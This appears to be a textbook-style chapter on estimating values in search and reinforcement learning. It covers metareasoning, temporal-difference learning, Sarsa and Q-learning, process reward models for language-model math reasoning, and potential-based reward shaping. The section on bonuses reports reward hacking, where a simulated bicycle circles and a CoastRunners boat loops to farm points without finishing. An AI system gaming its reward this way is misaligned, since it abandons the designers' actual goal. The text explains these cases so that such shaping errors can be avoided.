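Minimin's moves did improve with deeper search, but Hansson and Mayer traced most of the improvement to 17 of the puzzle's 181,440 positions, those with a Manhattan distance of 3 or less. The score is exact for the 15 that lie within three moves of the goal and too low for the other two. A deeper search is more likely to reach one of the 15, where treating the score as the true distance does no harm. When Hansson and Mayer gave all 17 a score of 4 instead, Minimin soon stopped improving, and at the greatest depths it was little better than random. Much of its original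 performance came from the goal position alone. In this puzzle, then, deeper search helped mainly by reaching the goal or positions very close to it.

Even the Bayesian program leaves much of the available information unused. Farquhar built a table that stored the average true value of each move for every pattern of scores in the search tree. On the Eight Puzzle, it could match any other method with almost 1,000 times fewer positions. But the table took eight hours to train and 100 megabytes to store, and he could not use the method on his larger problems.

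### The value of learning before a choice

An accurate score can also mislead a program that takes it at face value. Suppose a state offers two options, each independently worth 0 or 100 with equal chance. An agent that must choose without knowing their values gets 50 on average. If it will learn both values before choosing, it gets 100 unless both are 0, which happens one time in four, so the state is worth 75 to it. Being able to think further before choosing therefore raises the value of a state, just as knowing her own strength raised the value of high camp for the uncertain climber.

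Face-value folding back gives 50 for both agents, because both options average 50. An agent offered a certain 55 instead of this state should take it if it would have to choose blind, and refuse it if it would learn first. Even with accurate averages, then, the shortcut undervalues a state with several uncertain options if the agent will know more by the time it chooses. When the scores are noisy, it can also err in the other direction, because noise makes the best option look too good.

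Farquhar's estimator accounts for this kind of learning by assuming that the agent will find out the true values of all the frontier positions immediately after its current move and then head for the best one. If the values are independent, the chance that the best is at most v is the product of the chances that each is at most v. In the example, the chance that the best is 0 is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the expected value of the best is ¾ × 100 = 75.

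The assumption of independence considerably affects the state's value. If the two options are always worth the same, learning their values does not help and the state is worth 50. If exactly one of them is worth 100, as in Farquhar's example of a robot looking for a goal behind one of two doors, the state is worth 100 to an agent that will learn which one. The frontier scores are 50 and 50 in every case. Farquhar found fairly low correlations between frontier positions in the Eight Puzzle (below 0.25) and higher ones (above 0.3) in a problem where an agent had to find a good route across a ten-by-ten grid.

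In searches to a fixed depth, the estimator made better choices than Minimin on both the puzzles and the grids. On the Eight Puzzle, it needed two or three more levels than the Bayesian Problem Solver when searches were shallow, but caught up when they were deeper. On a larger grid, it needed about a seventh as many positions as Minimin. However, Minimin with corrected scores did at least as well on the grids, where the raw scores underestimated the remaining cost by a factor of about five. The estimator's gain there probably came mostly from better scores, not from allowing for future learning. On the puzzles, correcting the scores generally didn't change Minimin's choice, so the estimator's advantage more likely came from its use of probabilities.

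### Which policy the estimate describes

In the example with two options, the state is worth 50 to an agent that learns nothing before it chooses and 75 to one that learns everything. A real agent may fall between the two. If it picks the better option 80% of the time when the two differ, the state is worth ¼ × 100 + ½ × 80 = 65. An estimate can therefore be correct only for a particular way of choosing later.

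Farquhar also ties every value to a policy. He concludes that if an agent always chooses the action with the highest estimated value, its estimates are correct for its own policy only if they are the optimal values, at which point policy iteration stops. So if the agent's policy is not optimal, some of its estimates must be wrong.

Farquhar's example is a chess position in which sacrificing the queen leads to a complicated but certain win in eight moves. With optimal play, the sacrifice is worth a full point. But an agent that can see only four moves ahead may make a mistake partway through and lose, so for that agent the sacrifice may be worth much less. An estimate that is too pessimistic, however, may lead the agent to accept a draw in a position it could have won.

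He advises calculating values for an assumed policy close to what the agent will really do. Minimin fits this advice if one reads it as assuming the best choices within the searched region and some default policy beyond it. On this reading, a frontier score should describe how well the agent will do under the default policy, not how well a perfect player would do.

Neither program in the Eight Puzzle tests followed this advice fully. The Bayesian Problem Solver learned its probabilities from the lengths of the shortest solutions, and Farquhar trained his estimator on values that were optimal or nearly so. These scores reflect what a perfect solver could achieve from the frontier, and Farquhar admits that they may be too optimistic for his agent. Scores that an agent learns from its own episodes can avoid this problem.

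### The value of a computation

Learning before a choice can raise the value of a state, so an agent can ask whether a particular piece of thinking is worth the effort. In the example with two options, finding out both values is worth 75 − 50 = 25. But the agent needs to examine only one option. If that option is worth 100, the agent takes it, and if it is worth 0, the agent takes the other, whatever its value. Examining the second option could never change the choice, so it adds nothing to the 25 gained from examining the first.

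The same principle applies to any computation, which has value only through the actions it changes. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, uses a formula from his earlier work with Eric Wefald. Suppose the best move at present has an estimated value of α, and a computation will revise the estimate for a different move to some new value x, with probability density p(x). The expected benefit of the computation is

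∫ (x − α) p(x) dx,

where the integral runs over values of x above α. Below α, the agent keeps its present move and gains nothing.

For example, suppose the current best move is worth 60 and a rival is worth 50. After further search, the rival's estimate will be 30 with probability ¼, 50 with probability ½, or 70 with probability ¼. The agent would switch only in the last case, for a gain of 10, so the search is worth 2.5. If the new estimate could only lie between 40 and 58, the search would be worth nothing, because the agent would never switch. Searching the current best move further can also be valuable, because it may show that the move is worse than the rival.

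The agent therefore keeps performing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost, until no computation has an expected benefit greater than its cost. It then makes the move with the highest estimated value.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces this approach to work by I. J. Good in the 1960s and applies it to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a computer must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Delay could lead to cardiac arrest if her lungs are failing, but an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long stay in hospital and a high risk of dying from a disease such as pneumonia.

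The patient should have the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. The program has only a rough estimate of this probability, which it could refine with more calculation. If every estimate it might reach lies on the same side of the threshold, more calculation has no benefit and the program should give its advice at once. If the possible estimates lie on both sides, the program has to compare the benefit of a better decision with the harm from waiting. The threshold also changes over time, because a ventilator does less good the longer a patient in respiratory failure has gone without one.

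### When the stopping rule stops too soon

The stopping rule evaluates each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this the single-step assumption and show that it is untenable in general.

Suppose the best move is worth 60, and another move is worth 100 if two independent lines of play both work and 0 otherwise. Each line has an even chance of working, so the second move is worth 25 on average. If the agent checks the first line, that value becomes 50 or 0. Both are below 60, so this check alone cannot change the agent's choice. A rule that values each check on its own therefore gives it no value, and the agent never starts. But checking both lines would reveal a move worth 100 a quarter of the time, an average gain of 10 over the move worth 60. If each check takes 2 off the result, and the agent stops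 when the first line fails, the average deduction is 3, which leaves a net gain of 7.

Another method is to value a computation as if it would reveal everything, which gives 10 in this example. Farquhar shows that, before subtracting costs, this method gives an upper limit on the true value, so it can keep the agent thinking for too long. The greedy rule gives a lower limit, so it can make the agent stop too early. He also shows that the greedy rule is optimal for a single procedure when each step brings less benefit than the last and the cost of time never falls. The example doesn't meet this condition because the second check becomes valuable only after the first has succeeded.

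### The Othello test

Despite this weakness, Russell and Wefald's program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta program at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Alpha-beta search is a form of minimax that skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same heuristic evaluation.

Russell later refined the method so that the program could examine an opponent's replies one at a time instead of all together. The program must then estimate a position's value before it has examined every reply. If the opponent has ten replies and the program has scored six, the position's expected value is lower than the lowest of the six scores, because one of the other four may be worse for the program. The program can stop examining replies once the rest are unlikely to matter.

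Russell reports two sets of games against alpha-beta search, from randomly generated starting positions:

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for Russell's program | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions, Russell's program | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

The result at depth 6 rests on only eight games, and Russell calls the results preliminary. If the two players were equally good, a given side would still score 6–2 or better about one time in seven. Russell also adjusted the cost of time in his program until it played at least as well as its opponent, so the score is weak evidence of which program is stronger.

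More importantly, his program played competitively while examining about 60 times fewer positions at depth 6 and about five times fewer at depth 2. These counts exclude the work of deciding which positions to examine, so the saving in time may have been smaller.

Farquhar's experiments suggest a more modest role for this kind of control. In his tests on puzzles and grids, the largest improvements came from making better use of the scores already available, while choosing what to search and when to stop brought smaller gains. The value of a computation also depends on how the agent will use its result. Farquhar found that when one rule chose which positions to examine and another chose the move, additional search sometimes made the moves worse, because the search kept exploring positions that the second rule had already passed over.

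### Deciding how long to plan

In many games, only the clock changes while a player thinks, but in other settings the situation itself may change. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, give the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. More planning would lead to a better decision, but it uses power, and the storm may arrive before the rover has finished.

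Lin and colleagues treat thinking as one of the actions available at every step. In their model, the state includes the situation in the world and how far the agent's computation has progressed. Two rovers at the same spot can therefore be in different states if one has a nearly complete plan and the other has just started planning. At each step, the agent compares the expected cost of reaching its goal if it acts now with the expected cost if it thinks first, given that the world may change while it thinks.

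In theory, deciding when to think is not much harder than solving the original problem, because the time required grows at most polynomially with the planning program's running time. But in practice, the agent might have to run its planner to the end just to find out whether running it was worthwhile. Deciding also takes time the agent could use for something else, so it would have to decide how long to spend deciding, and so on without end.

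Lin and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that the agent will never think again after the present step, an assumption similar to the one behind the earlier stopping rule. The agent can still choose to think later, because it repeats the comparison at every step. Their programs estimate the benefit of further planning from upper and lower bounds on the cost of reaching the goal. The planner tightens these bounds as it runs. In tests on artificial problems, the programs did best where good decisions about thinking time could make a large difference.

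An agent that plans while it acts also has to decide how much of its plan to commit to. According to *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, most such search programs follow a fixed rule. Some always commit to a single action before searching again, and others always commit to the whole path to the best frontier position. The paper explores whether a program would do better to decide each time. If an action that leaves the situation unchanged is available, such a program could also stay where it is and search further, all the way to the goal if necessary.

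Programs can also learn when to stop computing instead of calculating it each time. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested one such method on three tasks: deciding when to stop a computation, dividing computation between competing options, and planning. It came close to the best possible performance on all three. It was also useful in an emergency-management scenario, even after they counted the time it spent deciding what to compute.

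## Learning the value from completed episodes

Folding back requires the probability of every outcome, which an agent often doesn't know. The agent can still learn implicit utilities from a record of past episodes, since each episode shows which ending followed the states it passed through.

The *Monte Carlo* rule averages the endings. After an episode that passed through s and ended at z, the agent updates its estimate of V(s):

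V(s) ← V(s) + α[U(z) − V(s)].

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1/n on the nth visit to s, V(s) is the plain average of the values of the endings so far. A constant α gives recent episodes more weight.

The *temporal-difference* rule doesn't wait for the ending. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it shifts V(s) towards the current estimate for s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

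where V(z) = U(z) at every ending. This is the recursion behind folding back, applied to one observed step at a time. If the agent also receives a reward r on the way, the target is r + V(s′).

Suppose a climber values base camp at 50 and high camp at 60, and α is 0.1. She climbs from base camp to high camp but fails to reach the summit, and the expedition ends with a utility of 0. Both rules lower the value of high camp from 60 to 54. The Monte Carlo rule also lowers the value of base camp, from 50 to 45, because the expedition failed. The temporal-difference rule instead raises it to 51, because she reached a camp she values at 60.

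The temporal-difference and Monte Carlo rules are closely related. The temporal-difference errors in this episode are +10 (from base camp to high camp) and −60 (from high camp to failure), which add up to −50, the Monte Carlo error for base camp. The intermediate estimates always cancel in this way if they stay fixed during the episode, so the rules differ only in which states they assign the error to.

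The temporal-difference rule has the advantage of updating estimates during an episode. A driver who expected to be home in 30 minutes, but has sat in traffic for 25 and has about 25 to go, can immediately raise her estimate for the whole trip. Under Monte Carlo, she has to get home first. For any fixed policy, both rules converge to the correct values if the agent keeps visiting every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Nobody has proved that either rule converges faster in general, but the temporal-difference rule usually does in practice.

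### Eight episodes and two answers

A textbook example shows what each rule assumes. An observer sees eight episodes of an unknown process with two states, A and B. One episode starts in A, moves to B and ends with 0. The other seven start in B, and six end with 1 and one ends with 0.

The process was in B eight times, and six of those times it ended with 1, so both methods give B a value of 3/4. The only episode that passed through A ended with 0, so Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0. But the temporal-difference rule, applied repeatedly to the same eight episodes until the estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4. A always led to B in the data, so the estimate for A stops changing only when it equals the estimate for B.

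Zero fits the data better, since it matches the one observed return from A exactly. Estimating the transition probabilities from the record and then folding back, much as Biro and Walker did with football plays, gives 3/4. This method assumes that B describes the situation completely, so that someone who reached B from A has the same prospects as someone who started at B. If that is true, all eight episodes are evidence about A, and 3/4 should predict future episodes better than zero.

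The assumption can fail. If B is a hospital ward and A is the ambulance, patients who arrive through A may be sicker than the others, and the state "on the ward" doesn't record that. Monte Carlo doesn't need the assumption, but it has only one episode to learn from. An observer who suspects that B leaves out relevant information should probably not trust either estimate much and wait for more patients to arrive through A.

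When the description of the state is complete, the temporal-difference rule tends to give more accurate estimates. In one standard test, a walker starts in the middle of five positions and moves left or right with equal probability. Leaving at the right end is worth 1 and at the left end 0, so the true values of the positions run from 1/6 to 5/6. Over 100 runs, the temporal-difference estimates were consistently closer to these values, both when the learner updated as it went and when it reprocessed all the episodes so far. The test suits the rule because the walker's position is all that matters.

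### Whose value the record contains

Neither rule includes the policy, but the policy determines which endings follow which states. In a long logbook kept by strong climbers who always try for the summit, the average value of going on from base camp will be about 56. In one kept by weak climbers who always try, it will be about 24. If half the entries come from each group, the average is 40, which is wrong for both. A weak climber who trusts that average and means to try for the summit will go on, because 40 is more than the 28 that going home is worth to her, even though going on is actually worth only 24.

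An agent can sometimes correct for a difference in policy by using *importance sampling*. Suppose all the entries come from strong climbers, half of whom turn back at high camp. The average ending from high camp is ½ × 40 + ½ × 70 = 55. To find the value for a strong climber who always tries, the reader weights each episode by the probability of its choice under her policy divided by the probability under theirs. Attempts get a weight of 1/½ = 2 and retreats get 0, so high camp is worth ½ × 2 × 70 = 70 for her.

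The method has two limits. First, the logged climbers must sometimes have done whatever the reader plans to do, since a logbook that records only retreats contains no information about the summit. Second, the weights can become enormous. With ten such choices in a row, only one episode in 1,024 matches the reader's policy, and it counts 1,024 times. In some problems with loops, the plain form of the method has infinite variance, and its estimates remain unstable even after millions of episodes.

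The weights also correct only for differences in the agents' choices. The chances of success on the summit ridge cancel out of the calculation because they are assumed to be the same for both agents. A weak climber who reweights the strong climbers' logbook will still estimate the value of high camp at 70, although trying for the summit from there is worth only 30 to her.

### Cliff walking

An agent that learns while it acts has to try actions that look bad, or it will never discover that some of them are good. So the policy it follows while exploring is different from the one it would follow if it always took the action that looked best. Two learning rules differ in which of these policies they evaluate.

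Both store a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, because an agent that cannot predict the next state cannot choose an action from V alone. *Sarsa* uses the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

*Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the best-looking next action, whether or not the agent takes it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

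The standard comparison uses a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that a step onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent takes the action it rates best 90% of the time and picks one of the four directions at random the other 10%. There is no discounting, and the comparison runs for 500 episodes.

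Q-learning learns to walk right along the edge, the shortest route at 13 steps. Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. After the first few dozen episodes, Sarsa scores roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning roughly −50.

The difference comes from the slips. At each square on the edge, the agent steps off with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025, so over ten squares it falls on about 22% of crossings. Each fall subtracts 100 from the return and sends the agent back to the start. Sarsa's estimates include these falls because a′ is sometimes the step over the edge, while Q-learning's estimates leave them out because stepping off is never the best action there.

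Q-learning's values are correct for an agent that never makes random moves. That agent would score −13 along the edge and −17 on a detour along the top row. But the agent using the values does make random moves. If those moves will stop when training ends, Q-learning's values are more useful, whereas Sarsa's are more useful if the moves are permanent. When the rate of random moves gradually falls to zero, both methods end up choosing the path along the edge.

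A variant, *Expected Sarsa*, replaces the value of the next action taken with the average value of all possible next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each. It still accounts for slips, but whether a particular slip occurred no longer adds noise. Over the first 100 episodes of cliff walking, it did better than both other methods at every step size tested.

Like search, Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and another leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards each average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. The first action is better on average, but early in training Q-learning prefers the second, because at least one of the further actions has usually been lucky. *Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience.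 It chooses the best action using one set and takes that action's value from the other, in which the action probably wasn't also lucky.

### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

Researchers now estimate values in much the same way for language models that solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the steps written so far, and each action adds a step. The episode ends with a final answer, worth 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The implicit utility of a partial solution is therefore the probability that the model will get the right answer from there.

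A program can restart a language model from the same line of a solution as many times as the budget allows, which is impossible with a climber at high camp. The share of the resulting completions that reach the right answer is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of that line.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this to train a *process reward model*, a second model that scores every step of a solution. Human labels are expensive, so they defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimated it by having a seven-billion-parameter model complete the solution eight times from each step. They considered labelling each step with the share of completions that succeeded (a *soft* label) or with 1 if any succeeded and 0 otherwise (a *hard* label). They trained on hard labels, mainly because those were simpler to use.

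A soft label based on eight completions is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.18 if the true chance of success is one half. A hard label is 1 if any of the eight completions succeeds, so a step from which the model succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of being labelled 1, and at 30% the chance is 94%. The average hard label is therefore the value of the step for an agent that gets eight attempts and always recognises a correct answer.

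The scorer was still useful. Wang and colleagues had a 67-billion-parameter model write 256 solutions to each problem and used the scorer to choose one. On 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, the chosen solution was right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 45.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the figures were 93.3%, 92.6% and 88.2%. The gain over the answer-only scorer on MATH is small, about eight of the 500 problems.

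*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the number of completions needed for labelling. It treats a partial solution as correct if any completion from it succeeds, and finds the first error by testing the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. At eight completions per test, a 16-step solution needs about four tests and 32 completions, instead of 16 tests and 128 completions. This method assumes that if no completion succeeds from one step, none will succeed from any later step, which can be false for a model that corrects its own mistakes.

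### Progress, as measured by another solver

A step can have a high value just because the steps before it were good. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore score a step by how much it changes the probability of success. In one of their illustrations, a search that can keep only two partial solutions keeps one whose last step lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops another whose last step raised it by 0.20, because the first still has the higher chance of success overall.

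They also measure the change for a different solver, which they call the *prover*. A very weak prover fails before and after nearly every step, so almost every step scores zero. Almost every step also scores zero with a very strong prover, because it succeeds before and after a step that merely restates the question, and often before and after a bad step.

This example shows why a moderately strong prover is better. Suppose a step raises the original solver's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2. A prover that makes K attempts and keeps any correct answer succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With K = 4, the step raises the prover's chance from 0.34 to 0.59, a gain of 0.25. With K = 32, it raises it from 0.966 to 0.999, a gain of only 0.03. When Setlur and colleagues tried several values of K with a two-billion-parameter solver, K = 4 worked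 best, ahead of K = 2 and K = 32.

The best prover can be weaker than the solver. For solvers with two, nine and 27 billion parameters, the best provers had nine, 27 and nine billion. The nine-billion model distinguished the largest solver's good steps from its bad ones more usefully than the solver itself did. A search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than using an answer-only scorer to choose among finished solutions.

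Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of the prover's progress to the solver's own estimated chance of success. The prover's progress is distinct from the solver's implicit utility and doesn't replace it. But it must roughly agree with what helps the solver, since a prover that uses an entirely different method may reward steps that the solver can't follow up.

### Whether a step is correct and whether it helps

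The mathematics determines whether a step is correct, but whether it helps depends on who has to continue from it. A pupil who correctly sets up an integral she cannot evaluate may fail to solve the problem. An incorrect step may do no harm if the pupil catches it, as when she writes 7 × 8 = 54 and notices two lines later.

Completion-based labels measure whether a step helps the completing model succeed, but many of their users want to know whether the step is correct. The labels would show this only if the model could finish from any correct step and could not recover from an incorrect one. A weak model fails after some correct steps, which then get labels that are too low, while a strong model recovers from some incorrect steps, which then get labels that are too high.

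Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested how much this matters. They trained scorers of the same size on labels from eight completions per step, from a larger language model that judged each step directly, or from human annotators. In one test, each scorer picked one of eight solutions, and only the final answer counted. In the other, ProcessBench, it had to find the first incorrect step or say that there was none. The ProcessBench score combines the success rates on flawed and sound solutions, so a scorer cannot do well by passing everything.

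| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Picking one of eight (% right) | First error, average | First error, GSM8K | First error, Omni-MATH (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The three sources of labels rank in opposite orders for picking answers and for finding errors. The differences in picking answers are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The differences in finding errors are large, but they come from the hard problems. On the easy word problems, completions gave the best labels. The comparison between completions and the judge is the cleanest because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels cover a different and smaller set, so the gap between them and the other two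 may partly reflect the solutions rather than the labelling.

The difference between judging whether a solution's reasoning is correct and predicting whether it will reach the right answer is clearest when faulty reasoning leads to the right answer. A scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data caught the error in 3.8% of such cases, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. The first scorer was very poor at judging correctness, but a high score was still right as a prediction, because the solution did reach the correct answer.

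Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of completions that had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Requiring only one success out of eight worked best, and results on both tasks got worse as they raised the threshold. This fits the distinction, because a correct step in a hard problem may lead to success only rarely, and a high threshold then labels it as an error. As a remedy, they kept only the solutions for which the completions and the judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

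The distinction also affects how to combine the scores of a whole solution. Multiplying them is reasonable if each is the probability that one step is correct, but not if each is the probability of eventual success. A strong climber who reaches the summit passes through states worth 0.56, 0.70 and, at the summit, 1. The product is 0.39 even though she has succeeded, because it counts risks she has already survived. The correct score is the last value, 1. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for scorers trained on completions, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on the other labels. Wang and colleagues had used the minimum.

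Later work is split in the same way but uses one name for both kinds of score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines its scores by the correctness of each step and notes that other researchers use the term for something like a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as the probability that the solution so far will end in a correct answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) makes the dependence on the completing policy explicit by writing both the soft and the hard label as functions of that policy. Completion-based scores and the progress scores of Setlur and colleagues are still used as baselines, for example in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026).

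Finding errors may not require labelling every step. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that was not trained on step labels and needed only 100 labelled solutions to set its probabilities and cutoff. In every category of ProcessBench, it beat a scorer trained specifically on steps, including by 7.7 points on olympiad problems and 9.2 on Omni-MATH. Its advantage was largest on the hardest problems, where completion-based labels had done worst in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

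### Whose success the score predicts

Even someone who wants the probability of success rather than correctness has to specify whose success they mean. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines this probability relative to a particular language model and finds that leading scorers often overestimate it.

This doesn't matter if the scores are only used to rank the options, because raising every score can leave the order unchanged. It matters when the score is used as a probability, such as to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds half the time, four independent attempts contain a correct answer 94% of the time. If the true rate is 20%, four attempts contain one only 59% of the time, and reaching 94% takes about a dozen. A scorer that ranks answers well can still overestimate how often they are correct. On one set of hard problems, the judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*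 scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time, yet its average stated probability was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of such errors. Let r be the score, q₁ the true chance of success for the model that produced the training completions, and q₂ the true chance for the model that will use the score. Then

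r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is the scorer's error, and the second is the difference between the two solvers. Suppose a weak climber reads in a guidebook based on strong climbers that the summit attempt is worth 72. Its true value is 70 for strong climbers and 30 for her. The guidebook's value is therefore 42 too high for her, of which 2 is the author's error and 40 is the difference between the climbers. A longer record of strong climbers would reduce only the author's error.

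To look for the second kind of error, Qiao and colleagues had a weak two-billion-parameter model complete partial solutions to problems with pictures, 16 times each, and compared its success rate with the scores. On average, the scores were too high on problems like those in training, and more so on unfamiliar ones. The familiar problems are better evidence of error from a mismatch between solvers. A separate test without a mismatch showed that the scorer makes larger errors on unfamiliar problems anyway, so the two causes are hard to tell apart there.

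Qiao and colleagues' correction uses several scorers and gives more weight to the lower scores. A scorer that predicts r has its weight multiplied by e^(−r/β), so a smaller β lowers the estimate further. If two equally trusted scorers predict 0.8 and 0.4, and β is 0.4, the combined estimate falls from 0.60 to about 0.51. They report more accurate estimates with the full method, which also learns which scorers to trust. But the size of the correction depends on how much the scorers disagree, not on how weak the solver is. If the scorers all learned from the same strong model and predict 0.7, the estimate stays at 0.7, even for a solver that would succeed 30% of the time.

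Another approach is to fit a correction to observed results. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) describes a learned correction that turns a score into a range of plausible success rates, so that a user can act on a cautious figure from the lower end. On MATH problems and harder AIME problems, it made the probabilities substantially more accurate for scorers that already ranked solutions reliably. If the observed results come from the solver that will use the scores, this kind of correction measures the gap between the two solvers directly, but it needs new completions whenever the solver changes.

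## Mistakes that come from confusing the two, and how to detect them

The weak climber who will try for the summit regardless should go home from base camp, because going home is worth 28 to her and going on is worth 24. Suppose a sponsor who wants her to reach the summit offers a bonus of 40 for getting to high camp, since high camp is on the way. She has a 0.8 chance of collecting it, so going on now scores 24 + 0.8 × 40 = 56. She sets out, even though going on is still worth only 24 when judged by its endings, less than the 28 for going home.

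The bonus happens to equal the explicit utility of high camp, which is what turning back there is worth. But she isn't going to turn back there, so her score counts high camp as an ending in addition to the real one. Any bonus above 5 changes her decision, because 0.8 × 5 equals the gap of 4. A strong climber would have gone on anyway, so a sponsor who tried the scheme only on strong climbers wouldn't notice the problem.

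### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

The mistake gets worse if the agent can return to the state. Suppose the strong climber can walk safely back down to base camp and climb again, with a bonus of 40 each time she reaches high camp. Each climb still has a 0.2 chance of ending the expedition, so on average she reaches high camp four times and collects 160. Climbing once and then trying for the summit scores only 56 + 32 = 88. Going up and down scores higher, although it is certain to end in failure, with a utility of 0.

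Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. The agent received a reward whenever it headed for the goal and no penalty when it headed away. It therefore drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around its starting point, collecting a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

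Klassen gives a simplified version in which every step adds −1 to the score, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds an extra 3. A step forward and a step back together add 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that goes back and forth for long enough outscores one that reaches the goal.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case, an agent trained to steer a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

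Randløv and Alstrøm had added their bonus themselves, whereas the boat's points came with the game, and OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing. Ignoring the points and recording only how each episode ended would have exposed both problems, because the bicycle never arrived and the boat didn't finish.

### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and gave a form that is safe. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called a *potential*, for every state and pays the agent for changes in it. A step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

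F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem says that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Adding rewards of this form is known as *potential-based shaping*.

The proof is easiest to see by adding up the extra rewards along an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Without discounting, they come to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

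Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so a loop earns no shaping reward. With discounting, the total is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because the starting state is already fixed. If the potential is zero at every ending, shaping therefore lowers every course of action's score by Φ(s₀), which leaves the ranking unchanged.

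Suppose that, in the climbing example, high camp has a potential of 40 and every other state has 0. The weak climber receives 40 when she arrives at high camp and loses it when she leaves, whichever way she goes. Going on is worth 0.8 × (40 − 40 + 30) = 24, so she goes home. In general, shaping lowers the value of each state by its potential, whatever policy the agent follows, so comparisons between policies stay correct even if the agent never finds the best one.

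No other kind of added reward is safe for every possible set of transition probabilities. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that this holds even if the guarantee only has to cover a much smaller set of them. A flat bonus can still be harmless in a particular case. With a bonus of 4 for reaching high camp, going on is worth only 27.2 to the weak climber, so she stays at home. But the sponsor would need to know her chances to be sure of that.

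### Why the potential must be zero at endings

A designer might give "turned back at high camp" the same potential as "at high camp, still climbing", because the climber is in the same place. But the first is an ending, and U already includes its worth. If both have a potential of 40, a strong climber loses no potential by turning back, and she scores 40 from there. If she tries for the summit, she loses the 40 and scores 70 − 40 = 30 on average. So she turns back, although the attempt is worth 30 more.

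Grześ gives a starker example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the first ending whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no extra reward on the final step, but this doesn't work, because the same imbalance can arise in the states just before the endings. The weak climber, for example, would keep the 40 she received on reaching high camp.

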